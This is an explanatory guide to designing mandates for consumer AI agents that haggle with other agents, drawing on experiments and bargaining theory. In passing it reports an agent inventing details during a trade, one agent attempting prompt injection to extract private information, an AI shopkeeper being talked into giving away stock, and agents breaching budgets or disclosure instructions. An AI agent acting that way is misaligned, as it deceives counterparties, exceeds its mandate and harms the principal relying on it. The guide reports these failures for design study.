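# Guidelines for consumer AI agents that negotiate prices and terms with other AI agents

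## What negotiating agents do and which instructions they need

A negotiating agent is a program that makes and answers offers on behalf of a person or a firm. Computer scientists have worked on such programs for more than two decades. The recent ones run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, so they can haggle in ordinary sentences over nearly anything, such as a used sofa, a refund or a salary. A language model can also serve as an adviser that suggests moves or a coach that reviews the talks afterwards. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) distinguishes these roles from that of a delegate, which negotiates in the party's place. Delegates are the hardest to handle because they may agree to a bad deal before the person can reject it, whereas a person can ignore an adviser's bad suggestion.

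Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which AI agents traded employees' real belongings with one another, shows that delegation works on a small scale. How to instruct such agents is much less settled. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic has been asking law firms how lawyers push a client's case while still respecting the need for a reasonable outcome. If the other side is also an AI agent, it can learn to exploit any fixed habit of the first agent.

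### One sale from start to finish

A buyer and a seller each use an AI agent to haggle over a second-hand bicycle. An agent's *principal* is the person or firm it acts for, so the buyer is one agent's principal and the seller is the other's. From the buyer's side, the seller and the seller's agent are both *counterparties*.

The buyer's agent first interviews her about frame size, condition and budget, and learns that a nearby repair shop sells a comparable bicycle for $80. Buying from the shop is her *outside option*, what she gets if this negotiation ends without a deal. It also sets her *reservation price*, the worst price she would accept, at $80, because above that she would do better at the shop. The seller knows a dealer who will pay $50 on the spot, so his reservation price is $50. Neither agent knows the other side's reservation price. Any price between $50 and $80 leaves both people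 better off than no deal, and this *bargaining range* is $30 wide. At a price of *p* dollars, the buyer gains 80 − *p* dollars and the seller gains *p* − 50. These gains add up to $30 at any price, so haggling only changes how the buyer and seller divide the $30, while if they fail to agree they lose all of it.

In Project Deal, the interviews took less than ten minutes. Anthropic turned each participant's answers about goods, prices and bargaining style into a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before it starts. Such a prompt is a simple form of *mandate*, the recorded authority that a principal gives an agent, with its task, limits and rules. For the bicycle, it might read: "Buy a roadworthy bicycle with a medium frame. Pay at most $80. Ask me before agreeing to anything above $70." The last instruction creates a *check-back*, a point where the agent must ask its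 principal before continuing. Project Deal had no check-backs once trading began, but Anthropic said it does not think agents should operate this way in the real world.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, wrote a similarly short mandate for the buyer agents in their simulated negotiations. It gives the product, its retail price and a budget. The agent must seek the lowest possible price within that budget, reject anything above it, and not reveal the budget "unless necessary". The agent therefore has to judge for itself when disclosure is necessary, and an insistent seller will claim that it is.

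Next the agent needs a counterparty. One buyer's agent in Project Deal, whose principal wanted it to talk like an exasperated cowboy, advertised for a bicycle of any kind and mentioned that it had up to $100 to spend. (Every participant in that market had the same $100, so this revealed less than it would have among strangers.) Another agent offered a ten-year-old folding bicycle in need of some repair for around $75. The buyer's agent offered $55 and described this as meeting in the middle, although nobody had named a lower figure. The seller's agent proposed splitting the difference at $65, and the buyer's agent agreed. In the invented example, the buyer and seller would gain $15 each at that price. But the real price was the midpoint of the two opening numbers. If the buyer's agent had opened at $45 and the seller's agent had still split the difference, the bicycle would have sold for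 $60.

Other negotiations take longer. In Zhu and colleagues' set-up, the buyer's agent opens and the two agents take turns. In each round, the buyer's agent accepts, refuses or continues negotiating. Thirty rounds without an agreement count as a refusal. Either side can try to end the negotiation early with an *ultimatum*, a final offer that the other side can only accept or refuse.

### Where there is anything to bargain over

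Most shopping is unlike the bicycle sale because the retailer posts a take-it-or-leave-it price. The agent can pay it, compare other shops or wait for a discount, but it has nobody to haggle with, and some retailers block outside agents altogether. The agent still needs the buyer's reservation price so that it can ignore anything more expensive, but it has no concessions to time.

One exception is eBay's Best Offer feature, which lets buyers propose less than the listed price. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) recounts how Green and Plunkett trained neural networks on records of past eBay sales to make such offers well. Zhu and colleagues imagine merchants that also use agents, which have access to the wholesale cost and try to hold the retail price. The products in their scenario include cars and houses, which people already haggle over.

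Trade between private individuals usually involves real bargaining. The item is often one of a kind, its condition is open to argument, and the asking price is only an opening offer. The bicycle example is a trade of this kind, and most of what follows about ultimatums and secrets applies fully here.

Scheduling a service is a mixed case. A bicycle mechanic's hourly rate may be fixed while the day, the pick-up and the order of repairs are all open. The agents bargain over these terms, and openness helps more than it does in bargaining over price. An agent can buy a bicycle without disclosing its $80 limit, but it can hardly book a repair without saying which days suit its principal. Even a free service can take some arranging. In Project Deal, one employee's agent offered a day with her dog at no charge, which led to what Anthropic called a surprisingly protracted discussion, in which an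 agent made up details about moving into a new home.

Business procurement, where firms buy from suppliers, has the most to bargain over: price, quantity, delivery dates, and the prospect of further orders. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) evaluates agents for a whole class of contracts by how often they close a deal, how many rounds they need, what share of the possible gains they realise, and how much of that share remains after a deduction for delay. A firm that buys hundreds of bicycles can accept a tough rule that loses one deal in ten if it gets a lower price on the other nine, but someone who needs one bicycle by Saturday may not want that rule. Results from procurement therefore apply only partly to consumers.

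### Ultimatums, exits and secrets

An agent that bargains needs instructions on at least three matters, and "pay at most $80" alone does not fully cover any of them.

The first is the ultimatum. Suppose the seller's agent writes that $75 is its final offer. If the buyer accepts, she pays $5 less than she would at the shop. Refusing means paying the shop's price, unless the seller's agent was bluffing and she could have had the bicycle for less, perhaps $65. The buyer's agent could also issue its own ultimatum of $55, which would save her $25 if the seller believed it and accepted. But if the seller refuses and the agent then offers $60, the seller will have little reason to believe its next "final" offer. Raising the offer also raises the separate question of whether the first ultimatum was a lie.

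Agents have failed at walking away, even though it looks simpler to leave when the price stays above $80. Zhu and colleagues found that some buyer agents bought above their budget, and others kept trading offers without closing or leaving. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) gives an example from the same research, in which a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, and the agent agreed to $900. The models in that test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well keep to a budget better.

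A *walk-away rule*, an instruction on when the agent must end the talks, can also become outdated during a negotiation. If the repair shop sells its $80 bicycle to someone else and the next cheapest costs $95, the buyer's reservation price rises by $15. An agent that still leaves at $81 follows its mandate but harms its principal. The agent has to notice the change or check back with its principal, because wording the limit more carefully would not keep it current.

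A *disclosure rule* specifies what an agent may, must or must not reveal. A seller who learns that the buyer will pay up to $80 can ask for $79, but a buyer's agent that reveals nothing may haggle for twenty rounds over a bicycle with the wrong frame. Required disclosures are easy to forget. If the seller's agent knows that the frame has a crack, the buyer has a strong interest in a rule that makes the agent disclose it, but the seller has little reason to write one.

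### What changes with a language model

Older negotiating software needed less guidance of this kind. Its designers gave each agent an explicit utility function, a formula that scores every possible deal, and a structured protocol for exchanging offers, as *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes. Such an agent negotiating over a bicycle would receive an offer of 65 and reply with 58. It could have a poor *concession rule*, the formula or policy for how fast it moves from its opening offer towards its reservation price, but a story about the seller's sick mother could not influence it because the protocol gave the seller no way to send one.

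*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* describes the intermediate steps as systems that learned to negotiate from human dialogue in 2017 and a 2018 design that separated the strategic decision from the sentence expressing it. Today's agents mostly combine the two. Their goal is written in a prompt, and they can give reasons for an offer, which *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes as a layer of persuasion on top of the price signal.

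Free text lets an agent use arguments that no one had to define in a protocol beforehand. The cowboy agent, for example, argued from the state of the tyres and a faulty latch. But any sentence can also reveal information that the agent should keep private. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared people and models in simulated bargaining and found that several small OpenAI models in the seller's role often disclosed their reservation price early, against their instructions.

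A language model can also misread its principal. "I'd like to pay about $60, $80 at the very most" contains a target and a limit, and an agent that keeps only the limit will settle for $78. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a later experiment in which agents traded books, each agent chatted with its principal for five minutes about reading tastes and then ranked ten books. Its ranking matched the principal's own on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic thought this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but the agent was still wrong about roughly two pairs in five. In Project Deal, an agent bought its principal the same snowboard he already owned. A more detailed interview, or checking with him before buying, would probably have prevented that.

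Finally, people and other agents can talk a language model into bad decisions. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists at The Wall Street Journal persuaded an AI shopkeeper to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. Agents also try to manipulate each other. Colliander reports that in one of more than 180,000 simulated negotiations run by Michelle Vaccaro, now at Harvard Business School, an agent tried to get private information from its counterparty through *prompt injection*, which uses outside text that an AI model wrongly treats as an instruction.

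Less blatant pressure, such as an opening offer, can also sway an agent. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) found that agents with information about a counterparty's preferences modelled them accurately and early, but did not reliably get better deals. The opening offers largely determined the final terms, much as they did for the folding bicycle. When agents had to state what they wanted in return before each concession, single turns looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. Adding another line of advice to the prompt may therefore not fix an agent.

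### Who writes the rules

Some instructions can only come from the user, because nobody else knows about the $80, the frame size, or whether the buyer minds being seen as a haggler. In Project Deal, one participant wanted to come across as nice to his colleagues, while another told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first".

The agent's developer sees failures across many sales and can guard against ones that no single buyer would think of. A natural rule for the developer to set is that the agent treats whatever the counterparty writes as a claim or an offer, never as an instruction. According to Colliander, Anthropic is weighing how often an agent should check back and how wary it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". Anthropic has also explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and rules, much like a power of attorney.

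A marketplace can set rules that bind both sides of a negotiation. For instance, it might require a signed record of the buyer's consent before any money moves. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, supplies such records for payments. It uses one mandate for what the agent is buying and a linked one for the payment, and both can serve as evidence in a dispute. AP2's *Life of a Transaction* describes a version for a user who is present, in which the agent assembles the purchase and the user authorises the final payment. This built-in check-back would have stopped the $900 iPhone purchase if the buyer had been attentive, but it doesn't address what the agent gave away while haggling.

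The buyer, the developer and the marketplace can also disagree. A buyer may want her agent to call $55 her final offer when she would pay more, while the developer may refuse to build an agent that bluffs. The marketplace could overrule both by making any offer marked "final" binding for a day, which would make honest ultimatums more believable and bluffing riskier. A rule's effect also depends on how many agents follow it. Sellers won't know if one buyer tells her agent to accept every final offer under $80. But if a developer builds the same rule into the agents of a million buyers, sellers' agents will soon open with an ultimatum set as close to the buyer's limit as they can guess.

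## What bargaining theory says about ultimatums and walking away

A seller's agent that opens with an ultimatum has to guess how much the buyer would pay, and a wrong guess can lose the sale. Suppose the seller would accept as little as $20 for an item and knows only that its value to the buyer is between $0 and $100, with every figure equally likely. The seller names one final price, *p*. The buyer accepts if the item is worth more than *p* to her, which has a probability of (100 − *p*)/100, and the seller then gains *p* − 20. The seller's expected gain is therefore (*p* − 20)(100 − *p*)/100, which is highest when the price is $60, midway between $20 and $100.

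At $60 the two sides trade 40% of the time. But the item is worth more to the buyer than to the seller 80% of the time, so the ultimatum kills half of the worthwhile deals. If all of those deals went ahead, they would produce an average gain of $40 each, or $32 averaged over every case. With the ultimatum, the total expected gain falls to $24. (The failed deals are the less valuable ones, so losing half of them costs only a quarter of the gains.)

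| Final price | Chance of a sale | Seller's expected gain | Buyer's expected gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 80% | $0 | $32 | $32 |
| $40 | 60% | $12 | $18 | $30 |
| $50 | 50% | $15 | $12.50 | $27.50 |
| $60 | 40% | $16 | $8 | $24 |
| $70 | 30% | $15 | $4.50 | $19.50 |

A seller who asks $50 instead of $60 loses only $1 on average, while the buyer gains $4.50. A developer whose agents act for both buyers and sellers therefore has a reason to make its selling agents ask for slightly less than each seller would choose.

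The calculation also assumes that $60 is final. If the buyer refuses, the seller learns that the item is probably worth less than $60 to her, and would do better to ask $40 than to keep it. A buyer who expects the lower offer will refuse $60 even if the item is worth $65 to her, so the value of an ultimatum depends on the seller's ability to stand by it.

### Commitment and deadlock

Schelling (1980), in an essay on bargaining from the 1950s, explained how a bargainer can make a final offer believable. His buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Announcing that he won't go higher proves little. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price now costs him more than the house is worth to him, and the seller can only take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer has gained by giving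 up his freedom to pay more. (The trick can fail, because the seller might pay the third party to cancel the bet.)

An agent can serve the same purpose. In another of Schelling's examples, a board of directors authorises its agent to pay at most $16,000, and cannot meet again for several months. This works if the agent cannot exceed its instructions and the seller knows it.

A consumer's AI agent usually fails the second condition because its prompt is private. When it writes "I'm not allowed to go above $60", the seller's agent cannot tell whether this is true. The buyer could show the seller a signed mandate with a $60 limit, even though she would pay up to $80. That might get her the bicycle for $60, but if the seller needs at least $62, she loses a deal that would have benefited them both.

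Letting an agent check back with its principal also weakens its commitment. If the agent can ask for another $10, the seller's agent will tell it to ask. Schelling noted that any visible means of escape can make a threat less credible, and he questioned the usual advice to give negotiators full flexibility. Most consumers should probably keep the check-back anyway, because it protects them from purchases they never wanted, while a firmer position on a second-hand bicycle is worth perhaps $10.

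Large sellers can commit to a final offer more easily because a retailer that gives way to one customer invites others to ask for the same. Someone who buys one bicycle has no reputation for firmness to protect, but her agent's developer does. If all of that developer's agents stand by their final offers, sellers' agents can learn to treat those offers as final.

A bargainer can hold firm more easily on a round number or one backed by a principle. Schelling thought it hard to stand firm on an arbitrary number like $2.07¼, since $2.02¼ would do as well. An agent that offers $60 "because the last three sold for that" has a reason to stop there that it would lack at $61.37.

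If both sides commit, they can lose a deal that both wanted. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter, each of whom signs a binding final offer before the other's arrives. The economist Vincent Crawford turned this danger into a formal model in 1982. Each side makes a demand, and if the demands clash, each privately learns how costly it would be to back down. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, summarises the result: disagreement can occur, and when a high cost of backing down is unlikely, every equilibrium includes some chance of it. (In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.)

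Weak commitments make deadlock unavoidable. A simplified version with the bicycle, whose bargaining range is $50 to $80, shows why. The buyer's agent can declare $55 final, and the seller's agent can declare $75 final. Each declaration has an independent 30% chance of turning out to be binding. If only one binds, that side gets its price. If neither binds, they settle at $65, and if both bind, there is no deal.

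When both agents make a declaration, each principal expects to gain $13.65, compared with $15 when neither does. But if only one agent declares, the other's principal expects just $12, so both agents have a reason to declare, and they end in deadlock 9% of the time. If declarations were binding more than two-thirds of the time, an agent would do better to hold back when its opponent was sure to declare. A developer that lets its agents call an offer "final" but only occasionally stick to it is therefore setting up this kind of deadlock.

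Very weak commitments do little harm. In Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, as both sides' power to commit shrinks towards zero, outcomes approach the generalised Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for dividing gains according to bargaining strength. In the bicycle example, declarations that bind 5% of the time cause deadlock in one in 400 negotiations.

### Why people refuse low offers

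In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. In a graduate lecture in *ECO2030*, Osborne (2018) gives the textbook prediction that the proposer keeps everything and the responder accepts any offer, but people behave very differently in practice.

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) ran the first experiment with the ultimatum game in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, using sums of up to 10 German marks. Falk gives the results in *Experimental and behavioral economics*. The 21 proposers offered 37% of the sum on average, and seven offered an equal split. When the participants played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32% and responders refused five of the 21 offers.

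Later experiments broadly confirmed this. Güth and Kocher (2013) report in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that proposers usually offer 40–50% of the money, which responders almost always accept. Responders accept smaller offers less often, and hardly ever accept those well below 20%. Because of these refusals, even a proposer who doesn't care about fairness earns the most by offering 40–50%.

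Güth and Kocher think that responders compare their own share with the proposer's and become frustrated when theirs is much smaller. But what people consider fair depends on how the players got their roles. When players bid for their roles in an auction and proposers paid about twice as much as responders, hardly anyone split equally, and responders got about a third of the total. Someone selling a bicycle that he bought and maintained may likewise seem entitled to more than half.

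If the seller's agent makes a final offer of $75, the buyer gains $5 of the $30 at stake, or 17%. Many people would refuse so small a share in a laboratory experiment. In a real sale, though, the buyer doesn't know that the seller would take $50, so she can't tell how lopsided the offer is. An agent told to "pay at most $80" will accept it. If she would rather pay $80 at the shop than feel cheated, she has to say so in the mandate.

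Refusing can also benefit a buyer if sellers expect it. Güth and Kocher point out that any division can be an equilibrium if the responder has a threshold below which she refuses. Theorists usually dismiss such thresholds because a responder who cares only about money would give in once she received a low offer. An agent with a visible, unchangeable instruction to refuse would not give in, so its threshold is a commitment in Schelling's sense and carries the same risk of deadlock.

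### Patience

Most negotiations allow a reply to an offer. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) analyses two players who take turns proposing how to divide a sum, with no limit on the number of rounds. Delay reduces the value of a gain, and each player's *discount factor* is the fraction of that value that remains after one round. With a factor of 0.9, a gain of $10 next round is worth $9 now.

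Let the buyer's discount factor be *d*₁ and the seller's *d*₂. Call the buyer's share *x* when she proposes and the seller's share *y* when he proposes. The buyer has to leave the seller just enough that he wouldn't rather wait for his own turn, so 1 − *x* = *d*₂*y*. By the same reasoning, 1 − *y* = *d*₁*x*. Solving the two equations gives the first mover's share:

*x* = (1 − *d*₂) / (1 − *d*₁*d*₂)

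For the bicycle, a buyer with a factor of 0.9 who makes the first offer to a seller with 0.8 gets 0.2/0.28, or 71% of the $30. She pays $58.57, and the seller accepts at once. If she is in a hurry and her factor is 0.7, she gets 45% and pays $66.36. The $7.79 difference is roughly what it could cost her if the agent mentions that she needs the bicycle soon.

Moving first also helps. If the more patient buyer lets the seller make the first offer, she pays $60.71 instead of $58.57. But AI agents can exchange offers within seconds, so little value is lost between rounds. Crawford (2013) notes in a lecture, *Behavioural Economics*, that the first mover's advantage disappears as both discount factors approach 1. Relative patience still affects the price. If the same losses from waiting build up over hundreds of quick rounds, the price settles near $59.62 whoever starts.

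The result depends heavily on the form that losses from delay take. Rubinstein also solved a version in which each round costs each player a fixed amount, as it might if an agent's developer charged per message. If the buyer's agent makes the first offer, and each round costs the buyer two cents and the seller one cent, the buyer's predicted share of the $30 is one cent. That prediction is not a sound basis for a concession rule.

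Evidence from people gives another reason for caution. Güth and Kocher report that the backward reasoning behind such models hardly ever matches how people bargain when delay is costly. In one experiment that tracked what participants looked up on a computer screen, they made early offers without checking how much money would be left in later rounds.

Crawford describes experiments by Alvin Roth and colleagues in which pairs bargained by text message with a time limit. Depending on the treatment, 8–33% of the pairs failed to agree, although all of them would have gained from a deal. Failure was most common when both people could see more than one fair way to split the gains or were unsure what the other side knew. An agent that argues for the market price in one message and the midpoint in the next may therefore make agreement harder.

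### Deadlines

A deadline can matter more than patience. In *Bargaining with Deadlines* (1999), Sandholm and Vulkan studied software agents that can make or accept offers at any moment. Each has a firm deadline that the other doesn't know. In the only equilibrium, both agents wait until the first deadline, when the agent facing it gives up everything.

A generous offer suggests an early deadline, so the agent that receives it does better to keep waiting. If the offer is accepted, the agent that made it learns that it could have held out for more. Discount factors and attitudes to risk usually make no difference. For example, a buyer who must have a bicycle by Saturday pays $80 if the seller can wait until Sunday, but $50 if he must sell by Friday.

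Hiding the deadline doesn't help her in this model, because deadlines are already private and the seller's agent just waits. *Dynamic Matching and Bargaining* (Hurkens and Vulkan, 2006) studies a market where traders know the deadline of whoever they meet and can meet someone else next period if they don't agree. Traders with longer deadlines did better there too, although differences in deadlines could cause delays.

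Real agents don't always wait like this. The folding bicycle in Project Deal, for example, sold quickly. Sandholm and Vulkan's result holds only if both sides reason perfectly and a deal is worth nothing after the deadline, so it is best read as a warning about what a patient, well-designed seller's agent might do to a buyer who is running out of time.

A user should therefore avoid giving an agent an artificial deadline. A buyer who says "get this done tonight" may just want to stop thinking about the purchase, but the agent could treat the deadline as a reason to accept $79 at 11:55 p.m. It is safer for her to tell the agent when she needs the bicycle and, separately, when it should report back. She should also tell it what to do when time runs out, for example "if you have no deal by Friday evening, buy the one at the shop". With that fallback, she could lose the savings from haggling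 because of the deadline, but it can't push the price above $80.

An agent also sets a deadline when it makes an offer that expires. *Ultimatum Deadlines* combined a mathematical model with an experiment and found that people who make final offers tend to set deadlines that are too short. Someone who is uncertain about the other side's situation should usually allow more time. AI agents have a particular reason to do so, because a ten-minute offer may expire while the other agent waits to hear back from its principal.

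### Setting the walk-away price

The $80 limit in the bicycle example came from a shop the buyer already knew about. Often she would have to look for alternatives, and then her limit depends on how much time and money the search would take.

Suppose comparable bicycles sell at fixed prices spread evenly between $80 and $120, and each further search costs $5 and turns up one of them. Let *r* be the highest price she should accept. At exactly *r*, the expected saving from one more search must equal its cost. A search finds a price below *r* with probability (*r* − 80)/40, and in that case saves (*r* − 80)/2 on average. Multiplying these gives an expected saving of (*r* − 80)²/80. Setting this equal to the search cost *c* gives

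*r* = 80 + √(80*c*)

With a search cost of $5, the limit is $100. She needs two searches on average and pays $90 for the bicycle and $10 for the searching. If an agent cuts the search cost to $0.50, the limit falls to $86.32. She then needs about six searches on average and pays $83.16 for the bicycle and $3.16 for the searching. In both cases, the expected total equals the limit. So it makes sense for her to accept $95 if she does her own searching, but her agent should refuse it.

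The search cost has to include everything, however. An agent can read another listing for next to nothing, but if every bicycle needs a test ride across town, the total may still be nearer $5. The agent should base its limit on the larger figure unless it can rule out bad bicycles from photographs and questions.

The rule also assumes that the agent knows the range of prices. If bicycles actually cost $95 to $135, an agent with a limit of $86.32 will search forever. When the assumed range is right, there is only about a 3% chance that 20 searches will all return prices above that limit. An agent that has failed 20 times should therefore check with its principal, or revise its estimate of the range if its mandate allows.

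The agent's price limit should rise as a real deadline approaches. Suppose the buyer must have a bicycle by Saturday, each search costs $0.50, and sellers won't hold a bicycle she has turned down. With two searches left, the agent should accept anything up to $95.75. With one left, the limit rises to $100.50, roughly the average price plus the cost of another search. With none left, the agent should accept any price in the range. Setting these limits in the prompt takes a short schedule rather than a single fixed number.

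The agent should also use these limits to decide how to answer an ultimatum. It should compare the final price with the cost of going elsewhere and ignore how insistent the seller sounds. If a marketplace makes it easy for a million buyers to search, sellers will probably cut their prices, and the agents will then have to estimate the range again.

### When an alternative changes the price

An alternative worth taking if talks fail won't necessarily improve the negotiated price. Suppose the bicycle is worth $110 to the buyer, and the seller would rather keep it than accept less than $50. If they are equally patient and have no alternatives, they split the $60 of gains equally and settle at $80. The buyer then finds a comparable bicycle at a shop for $95. She would gain only $15 there, compared with $30 from the seller, so her threat to leave isn't credible and the price stays at $80. If the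 shop charges $70 instead, she would gain $40 there, so the seller has to match the shop's price.

Under the outside option principle, established by the economists Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton, an outside option changes the price only if it beats what the bargainer would get without it. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea study a seller who can choose between two buyers. If the buyers value the item at $110 and $40, the principle predicts a price of $55, half the higher value, as if the second buyer weren't there. If the second buyer values it at $80, the price rises to $80. But Abreu and Manea also found equilibria at any price from half the higher value to all of it, and some with costly delays or a sale to the buyer who values the item less.

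The principle applies when a bargainer leaves by choice. Even a poor alternative helps if talks might collapse by accident, for example because an agent reaches its limit on rounds or the seller finds another customer. After a collapse, the buyer would still gain $15 by buying from the $95 shop, and the seller would gain nothing. In a deal, they would split the other $45 equally, which gives a price of $72.50, midway between $50 and $95. Splitting the difference between the two outside options, which gave the $65 price in the original bicycle example, therefore suits talks that might collapse by accident.

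An outside option can even hurt the side that has it. In *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, Wickelgren considers a seller who can end the talks and sell on an open market. Buyers who value the item less normally show this by responding slowly, but the seller's ability to leave limits how long they can wait. As a result, buyers who value the item highly no longer always accept at once, which makes the seller worse off.

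The most useful lesson for a consumer's agent is to look for one alternative that beats the current offer and mention it. Listing several worse alternatives probably won't lower the price, and it shows the seller how little choice the buyer has.

### Where language-model agents break the assumptions

These models assume that bargainers are worse off the longer they wait. Waiting doesn't hurt an AI agent itself, so its patience depends on how the prompt describes its principal's situation. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) told agents running on Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an early Google model, that they were busy and wanted to close quickly "even if that means settling for a slightly lower price". The prices shifted as if the agents had lower discount factors. A buyer who writes "I'm quite busy this week" may therefore make her agent concede faster without meaning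 to. She would do better to write "I need it by Saturday, and I don't mind waiting until then".

The theory also treats a reservation price as absolute. Deng and colleagues found in early trials that agents sometimes treated the minimum acceptable price as a target and compromised on it. Repeating in the prompt that the limit was absolute removed nearly all of this behaviour. Newer models may need less repetition, but consumers shouldn't bear the risk of overpaying if the prompt fails. The developer can use ordinary code to check each price against the limit before the agent can accept it.

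Such a check would also make ultimatums more believable. Schelling's ideal agent cannot change its instructions, but a counterparty may talk a language model out of following them. Schelling described how a bargainer can release an opponent from a commitment by arguing that it doesn't apply, for instance because the higher price includes a lock. That argument wouldn't change a payment limit set outside the model, though a seller could still ask for the extra $10 as a separate purchase unless the limit covers the whole transaction.

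Most of the models assume that both sides know a good deal about each other, such as the range of possible values or each other's discount factors. A consumer's agent has to estimate these from a few messages, and private information limits what any bargaining procedure can achieve, however well the agents reason. Agents also reason imperfectly, and Larson and Sandholm (2002) warn in *An Alternating Offers Bargaining Model for Computationally Limited Agents* that an equilibrium for fully rational agents generally stops being one when their computing power is limited. For example, an agent that waits silently for the seller's deadline may lose to a rival buyer who made a reasonable offer on the first day.

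Finally, two bargainers normally decide independently, but a buyer's agent and a seller's agent may run on the same model. The 9% deadlock rate in the bicycle example depends on each ultimatum having an independent 30% chance of binding. If two copies of one model always stood firm in the same situations, the rate would be 30%. A marketplace could prevent these deadlocks by allowing only one open final offer at a time, and by choosing one agent at random if both try to make one.

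## What theory says about sharing information and designing the market

Two agents could avoid many failed negotiations by telling each other what their principals would accept. But if only one agent discloses this, the other can claim nearly the whole gain from the deal. Revealing a reservation price may prevent a breakdown, but if the agents would have reached a deal anyway, it only moves money to the counterparty.

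When a deal has several terms, sharing priorities can benefit both sides. Suppose a customer hires a tradesman to hang a door. A morning visit is worth $5 more to her than an afternoon one, but he would save $20 by coming in the afternoon, when he has another job nearby. If both agents state these priorities, they can agree on an afternoon visit at $12 off. The customer gains $7 (the $12 discount minus $5 of lost convenience), and the tradesman gains $8 (the $20 saving minus the discount).

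### What an agent can safely share

A disclosure rule should therefore treat limits and priorities separately, although the two overlap. Any discount between $5 and $20 benefits both sides, so the customer's $5 is a reservation price, the smallest discount she should accept for changing the time. If her agent reports that exact figure, he may offer only $6. If the agent says that she doesn't mind when he comes, he may choose the afternoon and offer no discount. The agent would do better to say that she prefers the morning and ask what he would take off for the afternoon. He can then offer $12 without revealing that he saves $20.

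Agents can also exaggerate priorities. If the customer's agent claims that the morning is worth $15 to her, and the tradesman's agent claims that the afternoon saves him only $10, the agents will keep the morning visit and lose the whole $15 gain from moving it to the afternoon.

Experiments with people disagree about whether sharing information hurts the person who does it. *Tactical behavior and negotiation outcomes* (Weingart, Thompson and colleagues, 1990) found that sharing information seemed to make agreements more efficient, and that how much each side shared did not affect its portion of the gains. About 40% of offers followed a pattern of systematic concessions, but these were unrelated to the agreement's efficiency. *The Information Dilemma in Negotiations* reports two experiments in which revealing one's preferences hurt the person who did it. Its model predicts that experienced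 negotiators benefit most from such information when talks are mainly about dividing money and the stakes are high.

A retailer's agent that haggles all day is more like an experienced negotiator than like a neighbour selling a bicycle. A sensible default is for the consumer's agent to reveal one priority at a time, as part of an offer, and to share more only if the other side does too.

Hinting at a limit can sometimes even help. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied millions of online bargaining interactions. Items listed at multiples of $100 received 8–12% lower offers but were 15–25% more likely to sell. Buyers seem to take a round price as a sign that the seller is willing to come down.

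Whether the hint is worthwhile depends on how much the seller has to gain. Suppose he has a 40% chance of selling at $180, and a round list price changes this to a 48% chance at $162. If his reservation price is $50, his expected gain rises slightly, from $52 to $53.76. If it is $150, his expected gain falls from $12 to $5.76. An agent that rounds $198 up to $200 out of habit could therefore cost a reluctant seller money. (Schelling's advice about round numbers concerned where a bargainer stops, not where a seller starts.)

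### Why some worthwhile deals fail

No procedure can fully remove the reason to hide a limit. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved this in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* for one buyer, one seller and a single indivisible item. They assumed that each side knows its own value for the item but only a range for the other side's, within which any figure is possible. The two values are independent, and the ranges overlap, so nobody knows in advance who values the item more. Both sides are also assumed to be risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain.

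Under these conditions, no procedure can meet three requirements at once: the item changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does, neither side expects to lose by taking part, and no outsider puts in money.

In the bicycle example, a mediator could remove the buyer's reason to understate her value by charging her the seller's stated value, $50. It could remove the seller's reason to overstate his value by paying him the buyer's stated value, $80. Both would then report truthfully, but the mediator would lose $30, which is the entire gain from the deal. If each value is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100, worthwhile deals produce an average gain of $16.67 per meeting. Myerson and Satterthwaite's formula gives the same amount as the smallest subsidy that would let every worthwhile deal happen.

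The theorem covers every bargaining procedure, including two language models exchanging messages for hundreds of rounds. A mediator who asked both sides for their values could reproduce the outcome of any procedure, so a limit on what mediators can achieve applies to all bargaining. Programming agents to be honest doesn't remove this limit, because a buyer whose agent always reports her maximum price truthfully has a reason to give the agent a lower maximum.

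The conditions matter, though. In one of Myerson and Satterthwaite's examples, scaled up here to bicycle prices, the seller can value the bicycle only at $10 or $40 and the buyer only at $0 or $30, with equal chances. A fixed price of $20 then produces a sale exactly when the buyer values the bicycle more than the seller does. A fixed price also works if everyone knows that the buyer values the bicycle at more than $70 and the seller values it at less than $60.

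Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two parties can also trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough, or if the payment changes their wealth enough to affect what they would pay. This exception probably matters more for a house than for a second-hand bicycle.

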